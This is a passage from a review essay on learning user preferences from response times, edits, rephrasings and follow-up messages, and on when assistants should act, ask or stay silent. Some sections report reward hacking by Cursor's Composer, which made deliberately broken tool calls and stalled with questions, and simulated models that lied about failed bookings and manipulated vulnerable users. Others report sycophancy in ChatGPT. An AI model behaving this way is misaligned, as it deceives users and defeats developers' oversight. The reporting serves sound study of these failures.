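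Kaufmann and colleagues then tried real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared AI answers to 5,323 prompts. They ranked each annotator's times separately and grouped the comparisons by length, but the times were still not a useful signal of preference strength. They suspect the annotation task was the reason, because the recorded times also included stating how strong each preference was, judging the answers in several categories and justifying the verdicts.

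Agreement between annotators was a much better signal than timing in the same data. Four annotators had judged each pair of answers, and ranking the pairs by how far they agreed raised the reward model's score on a separate test, RewardBench 2, by 3.0 percentage points over the baseline. Using the annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which could be chance. MultiPref is one dataset, and timing might work better on a simpler task. But crowdworkers at least answer one comparison after another, and if some extra form-filling was enough to obscure the timing signal there, ordinary conversation will probably obscure it more.

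### The work of 2026

Research in 2026 has extended the theory more than the evidence. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem with pooling the choices of many anonymous people, as developers sometimes do. Suppose seven users in ten mildly prefer plan A (strength 0.5) and three strongly prefer plan B (strength 2). With a threshold of 1.5, plan A gets about 57% of the choices, though the average preference across all ten favors plan B. Response times reveal the stronger preference for plan B, because the people who favor it take 0.75 units on average to choose and the others take 1.9.

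Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each choice from its response time. They prove that the weighted average approaches the true average preference as the data grow, even if each person answers only once. They tested the method on synthetic data and on a laboratory dataset of choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. The choice-only method had a bias that more data didn't remove, while theirs did as well as a version that was given the threshold in advance. The main proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold, which isn't true of the cautious person in the table, though the researchers discuss adjustments for that case. Their method recovers a population average, so it could improve a reward model without revealing anything about the user who has gone quiet.

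Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a problem closer to an assistant's situation, in which a model must predict a new person's next choice from a handful of earlier ones without retraining. They analyze a simple one-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They prove that its predictions from choices alone stay wrong for some people even after unlimited examples, and that adding response times makes correct predictions possible. They also report improvements on synthetic data and on data from human decisions.

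None of this work tested people using a chat assistant, and no such test seems to have appeared by December 2026. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard datasets for training language models on human preferences don't yet record response times, so outside researchers would have to collect their own, though the companies that run assistants already have the timestamps.

It is also uncertain what such a test would measure, because these methods assume that a preference of fixed strength exists before anyone asks about it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), whose title refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback, cites sixty years of research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion, or constructed a preference on the spot from the context. It also finds systematic inconsistencies among annotators in two datasets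 of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If the insurance user spends the 40 seconds working out what they want, there is no fixed d for the pause to reveal, and the assistant's next reply may influence the preference they form.

### Reasoning backward from a pause

In the drift-diffusion model, close options produce slow choices. Someone who takes a pause as a sign that the options were close is reasoning backward from effect to cause, which psychologists call reverse inference. This inference fails whenever something else could have caused the pause.

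*Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) disputes one popular inference from reaction times, that fast choices are intuitive and slow ones deliberate. In its example, two experimenters test whether people intuitively favor ale or bourbon. One happens to offer ales that most participants like better than the bourbons, and finds that people choose ale faster. The other happens to offer better-liked bourbons and finds the opposite. The difference in speed reflects how much participants liked the particular drinks on offer, so neither result shows which kind of drink people intuitively favor.

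The researchers found the same pattern in real choices. They had 25 people make 70 decisions each between a selfish and a generous way of dividing money. Selfish choices were faster, at about 2.8 seconds against 3.1. But the divisions tended to favor the selfish option, which participants chose 64% of the time. Once the researchers controlled for how strongly each person preferred one division over the other, the difference in speed vanished. In an existing dataset, 41 people had chosen between $25 now and a larger sum later, with no significant difference in speed between the two. When the researchers analyzed only a subset of those choices, in which taking the money now was more often attractive, the impatient choices were faster.

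In a third experiment, 175 people decided how much of their money to put into a shared pot, at three rates of return. When the return was low, the faster half of participants gave 14% and the slower half gave 38%. When it was high, the faster half gave 70% and the slower half gave 58%. Changing the rate of return therefore changed whether generosity looked deliberate or spontaneous.

The link between decision time and preference strength explains these results, so they support it and count against any interpretation of speed that leaves preference strength out. For example, a company might notice that users accept plan B faster than plan A and conclude that people instinctively want plan B, when it may only have been offering plan B at a better price. Anyone inferring preference strength from decision time must also rule out everything else that could have changed the time. A review of the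 field, *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, likewise concludes that researchers must account for other influences on response time, such as task difficulty and differences between people, before they infer anything from it.

In *Rethinking fast and slow*, a commentary on the critique, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) replied that the critique applies less widely than it appears to. They agreed that nobody should label an answer intuitive just because it was fast, but argued that timing is still useful when an experimenter deliberately changes one thing and compares the results. One of their examples is a puzzle about Paul, who belongs to a group in which 99.5% of people are nurses but whose description sounds like a doctor's. In experiments by De Neys and Glumicic, people who went with the stereotype took roughly five seconds longer when the percentages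 contradicted it than when they didn't. People slowed down on the conflicting puzzles whichever answer they gave. Because the experimenters had introduced the conflict themselves, they had good reason to think it caused the delay.

An assistant's developers could use timing in this way. They might show half of their users a table that states the most each plan could cost in a bad year, and the other half a table of equal length without that information. If the first group replied ten seconds sooner on average, the added information would be a likely cause. The developers could use this result to choose a table, but not to determine whether a particular user is undecided, because they can't rerun that user's conversation with only the indecision removed.

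### What else can fill a pause in a chat

Participants in the laboratory see two options, know that they have to pick one, and press a button. In Li and colleagues' data, everything other than deciding, such as taking in the question, took only about 0.4 to 0.7 seconds on average. In a chat, it can take up nearly all the time before the user replies.

Reading alone could explain the insurance user's 40 seconds, since a 160-word answer takes that long to read at 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for silent reading. Typing adds to the delay, because a 20-word message takes half a minute at 40 words a minute, and a server that records only when messages arrive can't separate typing from thinking. The user may also have gone to answer the door. Or they may be struggling to work out how a deductible affects their bills, rather than weighing two equally attractive plans, and may have a strong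 preference once they understand the figures.

An app could correct for some of this by estimating reading time from the length of the answer, logging the first keystroke to separate thinking from typing, and checking whether the chat window was in front. But the corrections would have to be very accurate. At a threshold of 1.5, the difference between a weak and a strong preference was only 0.8 time units. If decisions in a chat took as long as those in the laboratory, a 10% error in estimating 40 seconds of reading would be about five times as large as that difference. People surely take longer over health insurance than over snacks, but the laboratory fits don't show how much longer. Each correction also requires more monitoring, and Li and colleagues recommend that businesses always get users' consent before recording response times at all.

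An invented example shows how much these rival causes matter. The figures are illustrative and don't come from any study. Suppose that 20% of users are undecided at a certain point in a conversation. Of the undecided users, 60% pause for a long time. Of the rest, 25% do too, because they are reading, typing or away from the screen. Among 1,000 users, 200 are undecided and 120 of those pause. The other 800 users produce 200 long pauses. So there are 320 long pauses, and 120 of them come from undecided users:

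Chance of being undecided after a long pause = (0.60 × 0.20) / (0.60 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 37.5%

A long pause nearly doubles the chance that the user is undecided, but an assistant that treated every long pause as indecision would still be wrong five times out of eight. This error rate depends heavily on how often decided users pause. If better measurement cut the share of decided users who show a long pause from 25% to 15%, a long pause would mean indecision half the time. For it to mean indecision 80% of the time, that share would have to fall below 4%.

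Waiting for a second long pause is of limited help, because someone who reads slowly or types with an eye tracker will pause both times for the same reason. For such a user, the second pause adds almost nothing to the first. If the two pauses were independent evidence, together they would raise the chance of indecision to 59%.

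## What models learn from rephrasing, edits and follow-up messages

Users' actions after an answer are usually easier to interpret than how long they paused. Someone who rewords a request, fixes a draft or writes back to complain often shows what was wrong with the answer. By 2019, Amazon had a system that learned from reworded requests, and Cursor now retrains a coding model several times a day on users' reactions. Both companies reported fewer failures. But this training rewards whatever users react well to, which has sometimes included flattery.

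### From a log to a training signal

In an invented log, a user asks the assistant in their email program for a letter appealing an insurer's refusal to pay for a knee scan. The assistant writes 500 words. The user asks again, this time for a half-page appeal letter, and gets one. They then point out that the scan was on March 3, not March 13, and the assistant corrects the date. The user deletes the last paragraph, sends the letter and writes nothing more to the assistant.

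A developer who wants to train on this log first has to find the feedback in it, usually by using a language model to identify messages that react to the previous answer. The developer then labels each reaction. Liu and colleagues use five labels: praise, a rephrased request, a complaint with a correction, a complaint without one, and a request for missing information. The second request for the letter is a rephrasing and the message about the date is a complaint with a correction, so both count against the answers before them. The deletion is an edit. The developer may count the silence at the end as success or ignore it.

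The developer can then train on the log in three main ways. With imitation, the model learns to answer the original request with the letter the user sent. With comparison, it learns that the sent letter was better than the draft. With scoring, the developer converts the user's reaction into a numerical reward, for example by subtracting a penalty for every word the user changed.

Each step can introduce mistakes. The user may have deleted the last paragraph because they had already phoned the insurer about it. The 500-word letter may not have been a failure, since the user hadn't asked for a short one. A model trained on many logs like this might learn to write short letters for everyone.

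### How Alexa learned from repeated requests

*Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system of this kind. Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, sometimes transcribed a request for the band Imagine Dragons as "play maj and dragons" and replied that it couldn't find the artist. Some people gave up, while others repeated the request more clearly. The system searched three months of anonymized logs from millions of customers for failed requests followed by successful ones. It then replaced the faulty wording with the successful wording before Alexa acted on it. Alexa didn't ask users to confirm the change, because the researchers considered confirmation questions a nuisance.

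The system treated requests as one session if each came within 45 seconds of the last. A session counted as a failure if the user ended it by interrupting Alexa, for example with "stop", or gave up after an error message. Otherwise it generally counted as a success. In simplified form, the system replaced wording A with wording B when:

Chance that someone who says A goes on to say B × chance that B then succeeds > chance that A succeeds

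Suppose 60% of people who said A went on to say B, and B succeeded 90% of the time. The left side would be 54%. At most 40% of people can have succeeded with A itself, so the system would make the replacement.

Annotators judged 93.4% of a sample of 5,679 rewrites to be accurate. In a live test, rewriting cut failures by more than 30%, and about 12 rewrites clearly helped for each one that clearly hurt. One bad rewrite changed a request for Lil Wayne's *Carter Five* to a request for *Carter Four*. Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that the first request had usually failed for a time, so people asked for something similar instead. Those listeners had changed their minds, but in the log they appeared to be correcting an error.

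Once such a system is running, its own rewrites also affect the logs it learns from. If Alexa plays *Carter Four* and the listener lets it play, the next batch of logs records another success for the wrong album. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), a later paper from Amazon, reports that ignoring this effect produces both false positives and false negatives over time. A version that tracked how each rewrite performed reduced defects by up to 31%.

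### What people write back to chatbots

Many people ask a smart speaker for the same songs, so one person's change of mind has little effect on the totals. Chatbot conversations are longer and more varied. Liu and colleagues studied two public collections of them. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare anonymous models, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their logs.

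Users often gave feedback. The researchers labeled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. In LMSYS, they found it in 43 of 74. In both collections, more than half of the later messages in long conversations contained feedback. Praise was rare and a poor guide to quality. In LMSYS, much of it came from people who were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did.

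To collect enough training examples, the researchers used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to find the feedback. On the fully labeled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. Of the messages it flagged, 39% contained none, so the training data included many conversations without feedback.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, which they used to train two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral. Some of the new answers were to random requests, and others were to requests whose first answer had drawn a complaint. For the second group, GPT-4o-mini wrote one set of answers without seeing the complaint and another set with it. The researchers tested the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and on 500 longer, harder questions from WildBench. GPT-4 graded the answers. These are the scores after training on WildChat,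 where higher is better:

| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests that drew complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the content of the complaints helped both models on the short questions and hurt both on the hard ones. With LMSYS as the training data, it helped only Vicuna on the short questions and again hurt both on the hard ones.

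Liu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that training on complaints may fix failures on easy tasks without teaching the model anything useful for difficult ones. The other is that WildBench requests tend to spell out what the user wants, and a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow stated ones less closely. It might, for example, shorten an appeal letter for someone who asked for full detail. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The second would be more troubling for an assistant that reads cues, because the users who explained themselves best would get worse answers.

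### Whether the graders miss the improvement

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that feedback is more useful than such results suggest, and that the language models grading the answers fail to notice the improvement it brings. They took a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions and had another model insert mistakes. One mistake made a database command remove all users instead of only the inactive ones. Two models, one larger than the other, then revised each answer, once with simulated feedback explaining the fix and once without feedback.

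The larger of the two revising models fixed 86.3% of the inserted mistakes without feedback and 95.6% with it. On 1,000 examples of real feedback from chat logs, feedback raised its rate from 70% to 89% and the smaller model's from 26% to 53%. For cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the researchers had a stronger model judge which revision was better. When the larger model had made the revisions, the judge picked the one with the fix 54.6% of the time on the inserted mistakes and only 34% of the time on real feedback. The judge tended to favor improvements in style and seemed to miss the mistakes that the revising model couldn't find on its own.

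The evidence from the inserted mistakes is fairly strong because the automatic check of whether a revision fixed the problem agreed well with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.81). Agreement was weak for real feedback (0.24), so the figures of 34%, 70% and 89% are much less certain.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train any models. They expect their findings to hold in training, but helping a model repair an answer is different from teaching it to answer other users. They had to discard about half of the real feedback they extracted because it reflected one user's preference rather than a fault everyone would want fixed. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. An assistant should make that change immediately, but a model that learned from it to make all pasta vegan would be worse.

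The graders' blind spot could still explain part of Liu and colleagues' results. In one of their comparisons, a reward model scored the answer written in light of the user's complaint higher only 19% of the time when it wasn't given the complaint, but 48% of the time when it was. If training on complaints makes answers plainer but more accurate, a grader that favors polished answers would score them lower. Nobody seems to have tested whether this caused the drop on WildBench.

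Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried telling the revising models only that something was wrong. The larger model's success rate rose by 3.4 points, compared with 9.3 points when the feedback explained the fix. A user who repeats a question often gives no more detail than the vaguer feedback did, so the repetition probably helps in the same limited way.

### Learning from edits

An edit can show what the user wanted in more detail than a complaint, because it contains the corrected text. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a model can learn from records of a request, the model's draft and the user's edited version. It analyzes three training methods: imitating the edited version, comparing it with the draft, and treating the amount of editing as a quantity to minimize.

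Their guarantees for imitation and comparison depend on an assumption about how people edit. For any two versions A and B of a text, they assume that:

Chance of editing A into B / chance of editing B into A = how often an ideal model would write B / how often it would write A

So if the ideal model would write B three times as often as A, users must be three times as likely to change A into B as B into A. The researchers also assume that every edit has at least a small chance, γ, of producing the best possible text.

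Under these assumptions, imitation works well when people edit thoroughly. Otherwise, the model learns to copy half-corrected drafts, and more data won't fix that. The guarantee for imitation allows a remaining error of roughly (1 − γ) × D, where D measures how far the original model's outputs are from the ideal. Comparison avoids this problem because the edited version only has to be better than the draft. With enough data, its error can become arbitrarily small, provided the drafts cover enough of the possible answers. Scoring drafts by how much editing they need works best when the original model already produces good answers fairly often and the amount of editing is easy to predict.

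The researchers tested imitation and comparison on emails and summaries. They didn't test scoring drafts by how much editing they needed, which they found hard to implement. A language model, Qwen 3 32B, played the users and had a hidden list of preferences, such as a professional greeting. Thorough users edited drafts to meet every preference on the list, while lazy users edited for only some of them. The researchers then measured how much editing the trained model's drafts needed, as a share of their length.

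For summaries, the untrained model's drafts needed edits equal to about 95% of their length. Imitating thorough users reduced this to 54%, but imitating lazy users reduced it only to 93%, as the theory predicts. Comparison reduced it to 83% with lazy users but raised it to 108% with thorough ones. Combining the two methods reduced it to 21% with thorough users and 36% with lazy ones. For emails, however, comparison alone did at least as well as the combination.

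Real users, who can get bored or change their minds halfway through, may be much less consistent than the simulated users, which had a fixed list of preferences. The results held up when a different language model simulated the user during testing, but that model used the same kind of list. The method also gives an unedited draft the best possible score, whether the user liked the draft or never read it. Misra and colleagues name a study with human users as a next step.

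### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor trains on real programmers. Its earlier Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, shows how developers can set such a reward. In a simplified example from Jackson and colleagues, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

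0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward was more complicated, but training had the intended effect. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If it had as many chances to make suggestions as the old model, the number accepted barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so most of the gain came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

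*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 Cursor post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar system for Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. Cursor's software records how programmers respond to the current version and converts those responses into rewards. The company uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights, tests the new version for serious regressions and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so the feedback is nearly always about the version being trained. Training on data from an older version would make it easier to reinforce a behavior past the point where it helps.

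In live comparisons with Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the programmer's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error. Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* how Cursor measures satisfaction in its product tests. It checks how much of the agent's code remains after fixed intervals and has a language model read the programmer's next message. A programmer who moves on to another feature was probably satisfied, and one who pastes in an error report probably wasn't.

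Composer also found two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. The first took advantage of how Cursor handled invalid calls to the tools Composer uses to read files and run commands. Cursor had been discarding any training example that contained such a call. On tasks it was likely to fail, where an honest attempt would probably get a negative reward, Composer learned to make a deliberately broken call so that the example would be discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures.

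The second was Composer's habit of asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since code it never wrote couldn't lower its score. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never scored another question lower than an edit, so the rate of editing would have collapsed if Cursor hadn't changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to go unnoticed when a model trains on real users, because people with work to do notice when the model fails them, and each hack then serves as a bug report. This argument is good when the failure is code that crashes, but much weaker when it is bad advice about an insurance appeal, which the user may not be able to check.

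### Why silence and acceptance can mislead

GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company first optimized its Copilot coding assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Programmers also accepted code and deleted it later, so GitHub began to track how many accepted characters stayed in the code as well as the acceptance rate. In an early version of GitHub's later training, the model padded suggestions with unnecessary comments, and GitHub had to add a penalty for them.

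Even code that users keep may be bad code that nobody has reviewed yet. Silence is at least as hard to interpret, because a user who stops writing may have what they need or may have given up and done the job by hand. The user with the appeal letter might learn six weeks later that it cited the wrong clause of their policy, after the conversation had gone into the training data as a success.

Training a model to reduce user complaints can make its mistakes rarer or just harder to notice. Suppose 100 of an assistant's 1,000 answers contain a serious mistake, and users notice and complain about 40 of them. After the developer trains the model to reduce complaints, they fall to 20. The model may now make only 50 serious mistakes, with users still noticing 40% of them. Or it may still make 100, but present them so convincingly that users notice only 20%. Both cases produce 20 complaints, so the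 developer needs some other check to tell them apart.

### When the reward is the user's reaction

In simulations, models have learned to hide their failures from users. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users gave low ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

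Another task involved undecided users, such as someone wondering whether to try smoking. Simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and could give higher ratings afterward. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. The researchers acknowledge this setup is unrealistic because it assumes every user who tries the harmful option enjoys it.

In a different task, a therapy-style chat, they made the feedback more realistic in this respect by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% did, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group and give the others appropriate advice. The users' background descriptions suggested who was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect remained when the researchers removed the hints of gullibility. A small group is enough because a model that can tell the groups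 apart can treat the 2% differently without losing reward from the 98%. To tell them apart, it has to infer from context what kind of person it is talking to, as a helpful assistant does when it reads cues.

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the false claims about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the problem, and showed no difference in the model that targeted 2% of users.

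These results came from simulated users and models of at most 27 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with real people, which would risk harming some of them. The closest evidence comes from two companies that trained models on their users' reactions.

OpenAI's April 2025 update made ChatGPT sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company believes that the update's changes, including a new reward based on user ratings, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first account, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

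Before the launch, some expert testers warned OpenAI that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and users in a small live trial seemed to like the model. The trial couldn't settle the testers' doubts, because it measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the positive results, finished the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later.

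The other company is Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to attract heart reactions from users of the Meta AI chatbot. They call hearts implicit feedback, though a heart is explicit under the definitions used here. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts.

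They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to predicted hearts, alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a larger one raised it by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The reward model also sometimes marked down appropriate refusals, because users rarely give hearts to refusals.

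The most visible change was a more cheerful, bubbly tone. Users often gave hearts when saying goodbye, so with too much weight on hearts, the chatbot began ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!"

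## Choosing whether to act, ask or stay silent

An assistant that has inferred something about a user still has to choose what to do about it. If a long pause means indecision only 37.5% of the time, as in the invented example above, the assistant could help, ask a question or say nothing. Since the 1990s, designers have had a method for making this choice, which is to weigh the chance that the user wants help against the drawbacks of interrupting, acting wrongly and doing nothing.

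### The calculation

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, set out the method in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software can take the next step. His example was LookOut, a program that read the email a user had open and estimated the chance that they wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that chance, it opened the calendar, asked whether to open it, or did nothing.

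The method compares the expected utility of each option, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. The figures here are illustrative. Let p be the chance that the user wants help. Help is worth 10 to a user who wants it, an unwanted action costs 15, and a question costs 2 whatever the answer. Silence counts as 0. Then:

Acting = 10p − 15(1 − p) = 25p − 15

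Asking = 10p − 2

| Chance that the user wants help | Act | Ask | Stay silent | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −12.5 | −1.0 | 0 | Stay silent |
| 37.5% | −5.6 | 1.75 | 0 | Ask |
| 60% | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | Ask |
| 90% | 7.5 | 7.0 | 0 | Act |

Silence is best when p, the probability that the user wants help, is below 0.2. Asking is best between 0.2 and about 0.87, and acting is best above that. The lower threshold is the penalty for asking divided by the value of help (2/10). The upper threshold is 1 minus the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for an unwanted action (1 − 2/15).

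Irreversible actions raise the upper threshold because mistakes do more harm. If the penalty for an unwanted action is 100 instead of 15, the assistant should be 98% sure before it acts without asking. If the penalty is 1,000, it should be 99.8% sure. So 90% confidence might be enough to open an enrollment form, which the user can close again, but it is far too low to submit the form.

Horvitz points out that the harm each choice does also depends on the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, and silence does more harm when the user is in a hurry. Suppose enrollment closes at midnight, which raises the harm of silence to 5 if the user wanted help. Asking is then better than silence when p is above 0.13, instead of 0.2. But the threshold for acting without asking stays at 0.87, as long as the user is there to answer.

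Someone has to choose these numbers, and the answer depends on whose interests they include. Horvitz counted value to the user, and LookOut let users set the values or the thresholds themselves. A company that added its commission on plan B to the value of acting would get a lower threshold from the same formula. The estimate of p can also be wrong. An assistant that estimates p at 0.9 when it is really 0.5 will act and lose 2.5 on average, when asking would have gained 3. But asking is the best choice over a wide range of p, so a rough estimate is often good enough.

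Several of Horvitz's twelve principles aim to limit the harm from wrong guesses. Users should be able to start or stop the help easily, and the software should do less when it is less sure. When LookOut couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week. It also learned to wait until the user had probably finished reading, so it waited longer when the message was longer. If the user ignored its question, it apologized and disappeared without asking again, but it waited longer first if it detected sounds of hesitation such as "hmm" or "uh".

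### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Before LookOut, Horvitz had worked on Lumière, a Microsoft Research project that began in 1993. It aimed to infer what people using software such as Excel were trying to do, and whether they would welcome help. *The Lumière Project*, a 1998 paper by Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, describes how the researchers first checked whether human experts could do this. The experts sat in a separate room, watched a copy of each user's screen and typed advice, which the users believed came from an experimental help system.

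The experts could work out users' goals but were usually unsure, and their bad advice did more damage than one might expect because users took it seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The experts saw this as a sign that they had guessed right, so they gave more advice of the same kind. With practice they became more cautious, breaking their advice into small steps and phrasing it conditionally ("if you are trying to do ...").

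These sessions also showed which behaviors were useful as evidence that someone needed help. People searched through one menu after another, paused suddenly after a burst of activity, undid what they had just done, or opened a dialog box and soon closed it without using it. Some lingered over one part of the document, and others took many steps to do something that had a shortcut.

Lumière combined this evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. In one part of the network, wanting help made both pauses and menu searches more likely, but distraction could also cause pauses. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of users want help at a given moment, and that pauses are twice as common and menu searches five times as common among them as among other users. If the two cues are otherwise unrelated, a pause alone raises the chance that a user wants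 help from 10% to 18%, and a pause with a menu search raises it to 53%. With the thresholds above, the software should stay silent in the first case and ask in the second.

Older evidence counted for less, and the researchers sometimes gave it a half-life measured in user actions. They could also adjust the system's timings to each user's working speed, so that a slow worker wouldn't always appear to be pausing. When the chance that the user wanted help passed a threshold, a small window appeared with suggestions and a "volume control" for changing the threshold. If the user ignored the window, it closed with a brief apology.

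A descendant of this system shipped in January 1997 as the Office Assistant in Office 97, where its best-known character was a paperclip called Clippy. It covered far more user goals than the prototype, up to thousands in each application, but its reasoning was shallower. It kept no record of a user's skill, considered only a few recent actions, and didn't combine those actions with the words of a user's question. The Bayesian models ran only when the user asked for help, so they no longer decided when to interrupt. Horvitz writes in *Lumiere Project* that the Office team instead used relatively simple rules to bring up tips, which the researchers had worried would distract people.

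Under one rule that became notorious, when someone began a document by typing "Dear", a name and the return key, the Assistant remarked that they seemed to be writing a letter and offered to help. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, calls this "the mistake" in the Clippy chapter of his memoir, *Hardcore Software*. Anyone who accepted the offer got a complicated set of options, most of which went unused. Sinofsky thinks the AI wasn't good enough, because Office had too many commands for it to guess what a user needed, and he disputes the idea that Office simply used too little of the research. Tandy Trower, who had founded Microsoft's interface design team, thinks part of the trouble may have been that the Office team chose for itself which tasks to offer help with. In *Bob and Beyond*, Trower (2010) recalls that the Assistant kept appearing uninvited however often people dismissed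 it, and that most of the characters danced when someone saved a file.

Microsoft never released the full research version to Office's users, so nobody knows whether it would have annoyed them less. But better recognition of letters wouldn't have fixed one problem with the letter rule. Someone who types "Dear" and a name is almost certainly writing a letter, but they are much less likely to want help with it, and p is the chance that they want help. The help was also of little value because the options were so complicated, and the interruption was very disruptive. Microsoft later turned the Assistant off by default and then, according to BGR's *What Happened To Clippy?*, removed it in Office 2007.

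### Offers of help at better and worse moments

Researchers now test unrequested offers mainly in coding assistants. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) added such offers to a JetBrains programming tool and followed 15 professional developers for five days of ordinary work. The assistant offered to suggest improvements after a developer gave it a vague instruction, rejected one of its edits, or made a commit, which records a finished batch of changes in the project's history.

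Developers opened 52% of the 155 offers that followed a commit and 46% of the 35 that followed a vague instruction. After a rejected edit, they opened only 31% of 39 offers and actively dismissed 62%. Developers who had just rejected an edit often knew what they wanted to do next, so a rejection didn't always mean they needed help. One said the offers felt "like advertisement". The rates stayed about the same all week, so unfamiliarity probably wasn't the reason for the dismissals.

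Opening the chat panel automatically had felt intrusive in a pilot, so the final version showed a small notification first. If opening an offer is a rough sign of wanting help, even the commit offers were in the range where, by the earlier figures, the assistant should ask. About two-thirds of participants said the assistant let them finish tasks faster, but only 27% rated its suggestions as reliable. Developers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to suggested code when the assistant had started the chat, and 101 seconds when they had started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues attribute the difference to better timing, but the developers may have brought harder problems to the chats they started, or examined unrequested code less carefully.

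Some tools stay silent when users show signs of difficulty. The system in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) withholds suggestions when a programmer is typing fast, making frequent corrections or running into many errors. Lumière counted undoing an action as evidence that the user needed help, so the two systems respond to similar behavior in opposite ways. Both could be right, because people who are struggling may need more help but also find interruptions more disruptive. Suppose difficulty raises p from 0.3 to 0.5 but raises the disruption caused by a question from 2 to 5.5. The value of asking falls from 1 to −0.5, so the assistant should wait for a calmer moment. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) cites evidence that programmers often dismiss badly timed suggestions without reading them, in which case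 the suggestions interrupt without helping.

Web survey respondents who don't understand a question rarely ask for an explanation. Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, cite studies in which often fewer than 10% of respondents used optional clarifications. They built a system that predicted difficulty from mouse movements and the skin's electrical activity, which changes with arousal. When it predicted difficulty, a language model offered an explanation. The system adjusted its threshold to each person during the session, because a fixed rule, such as offering help after 30 seconds of inactivity, misjudges people who work slowly.

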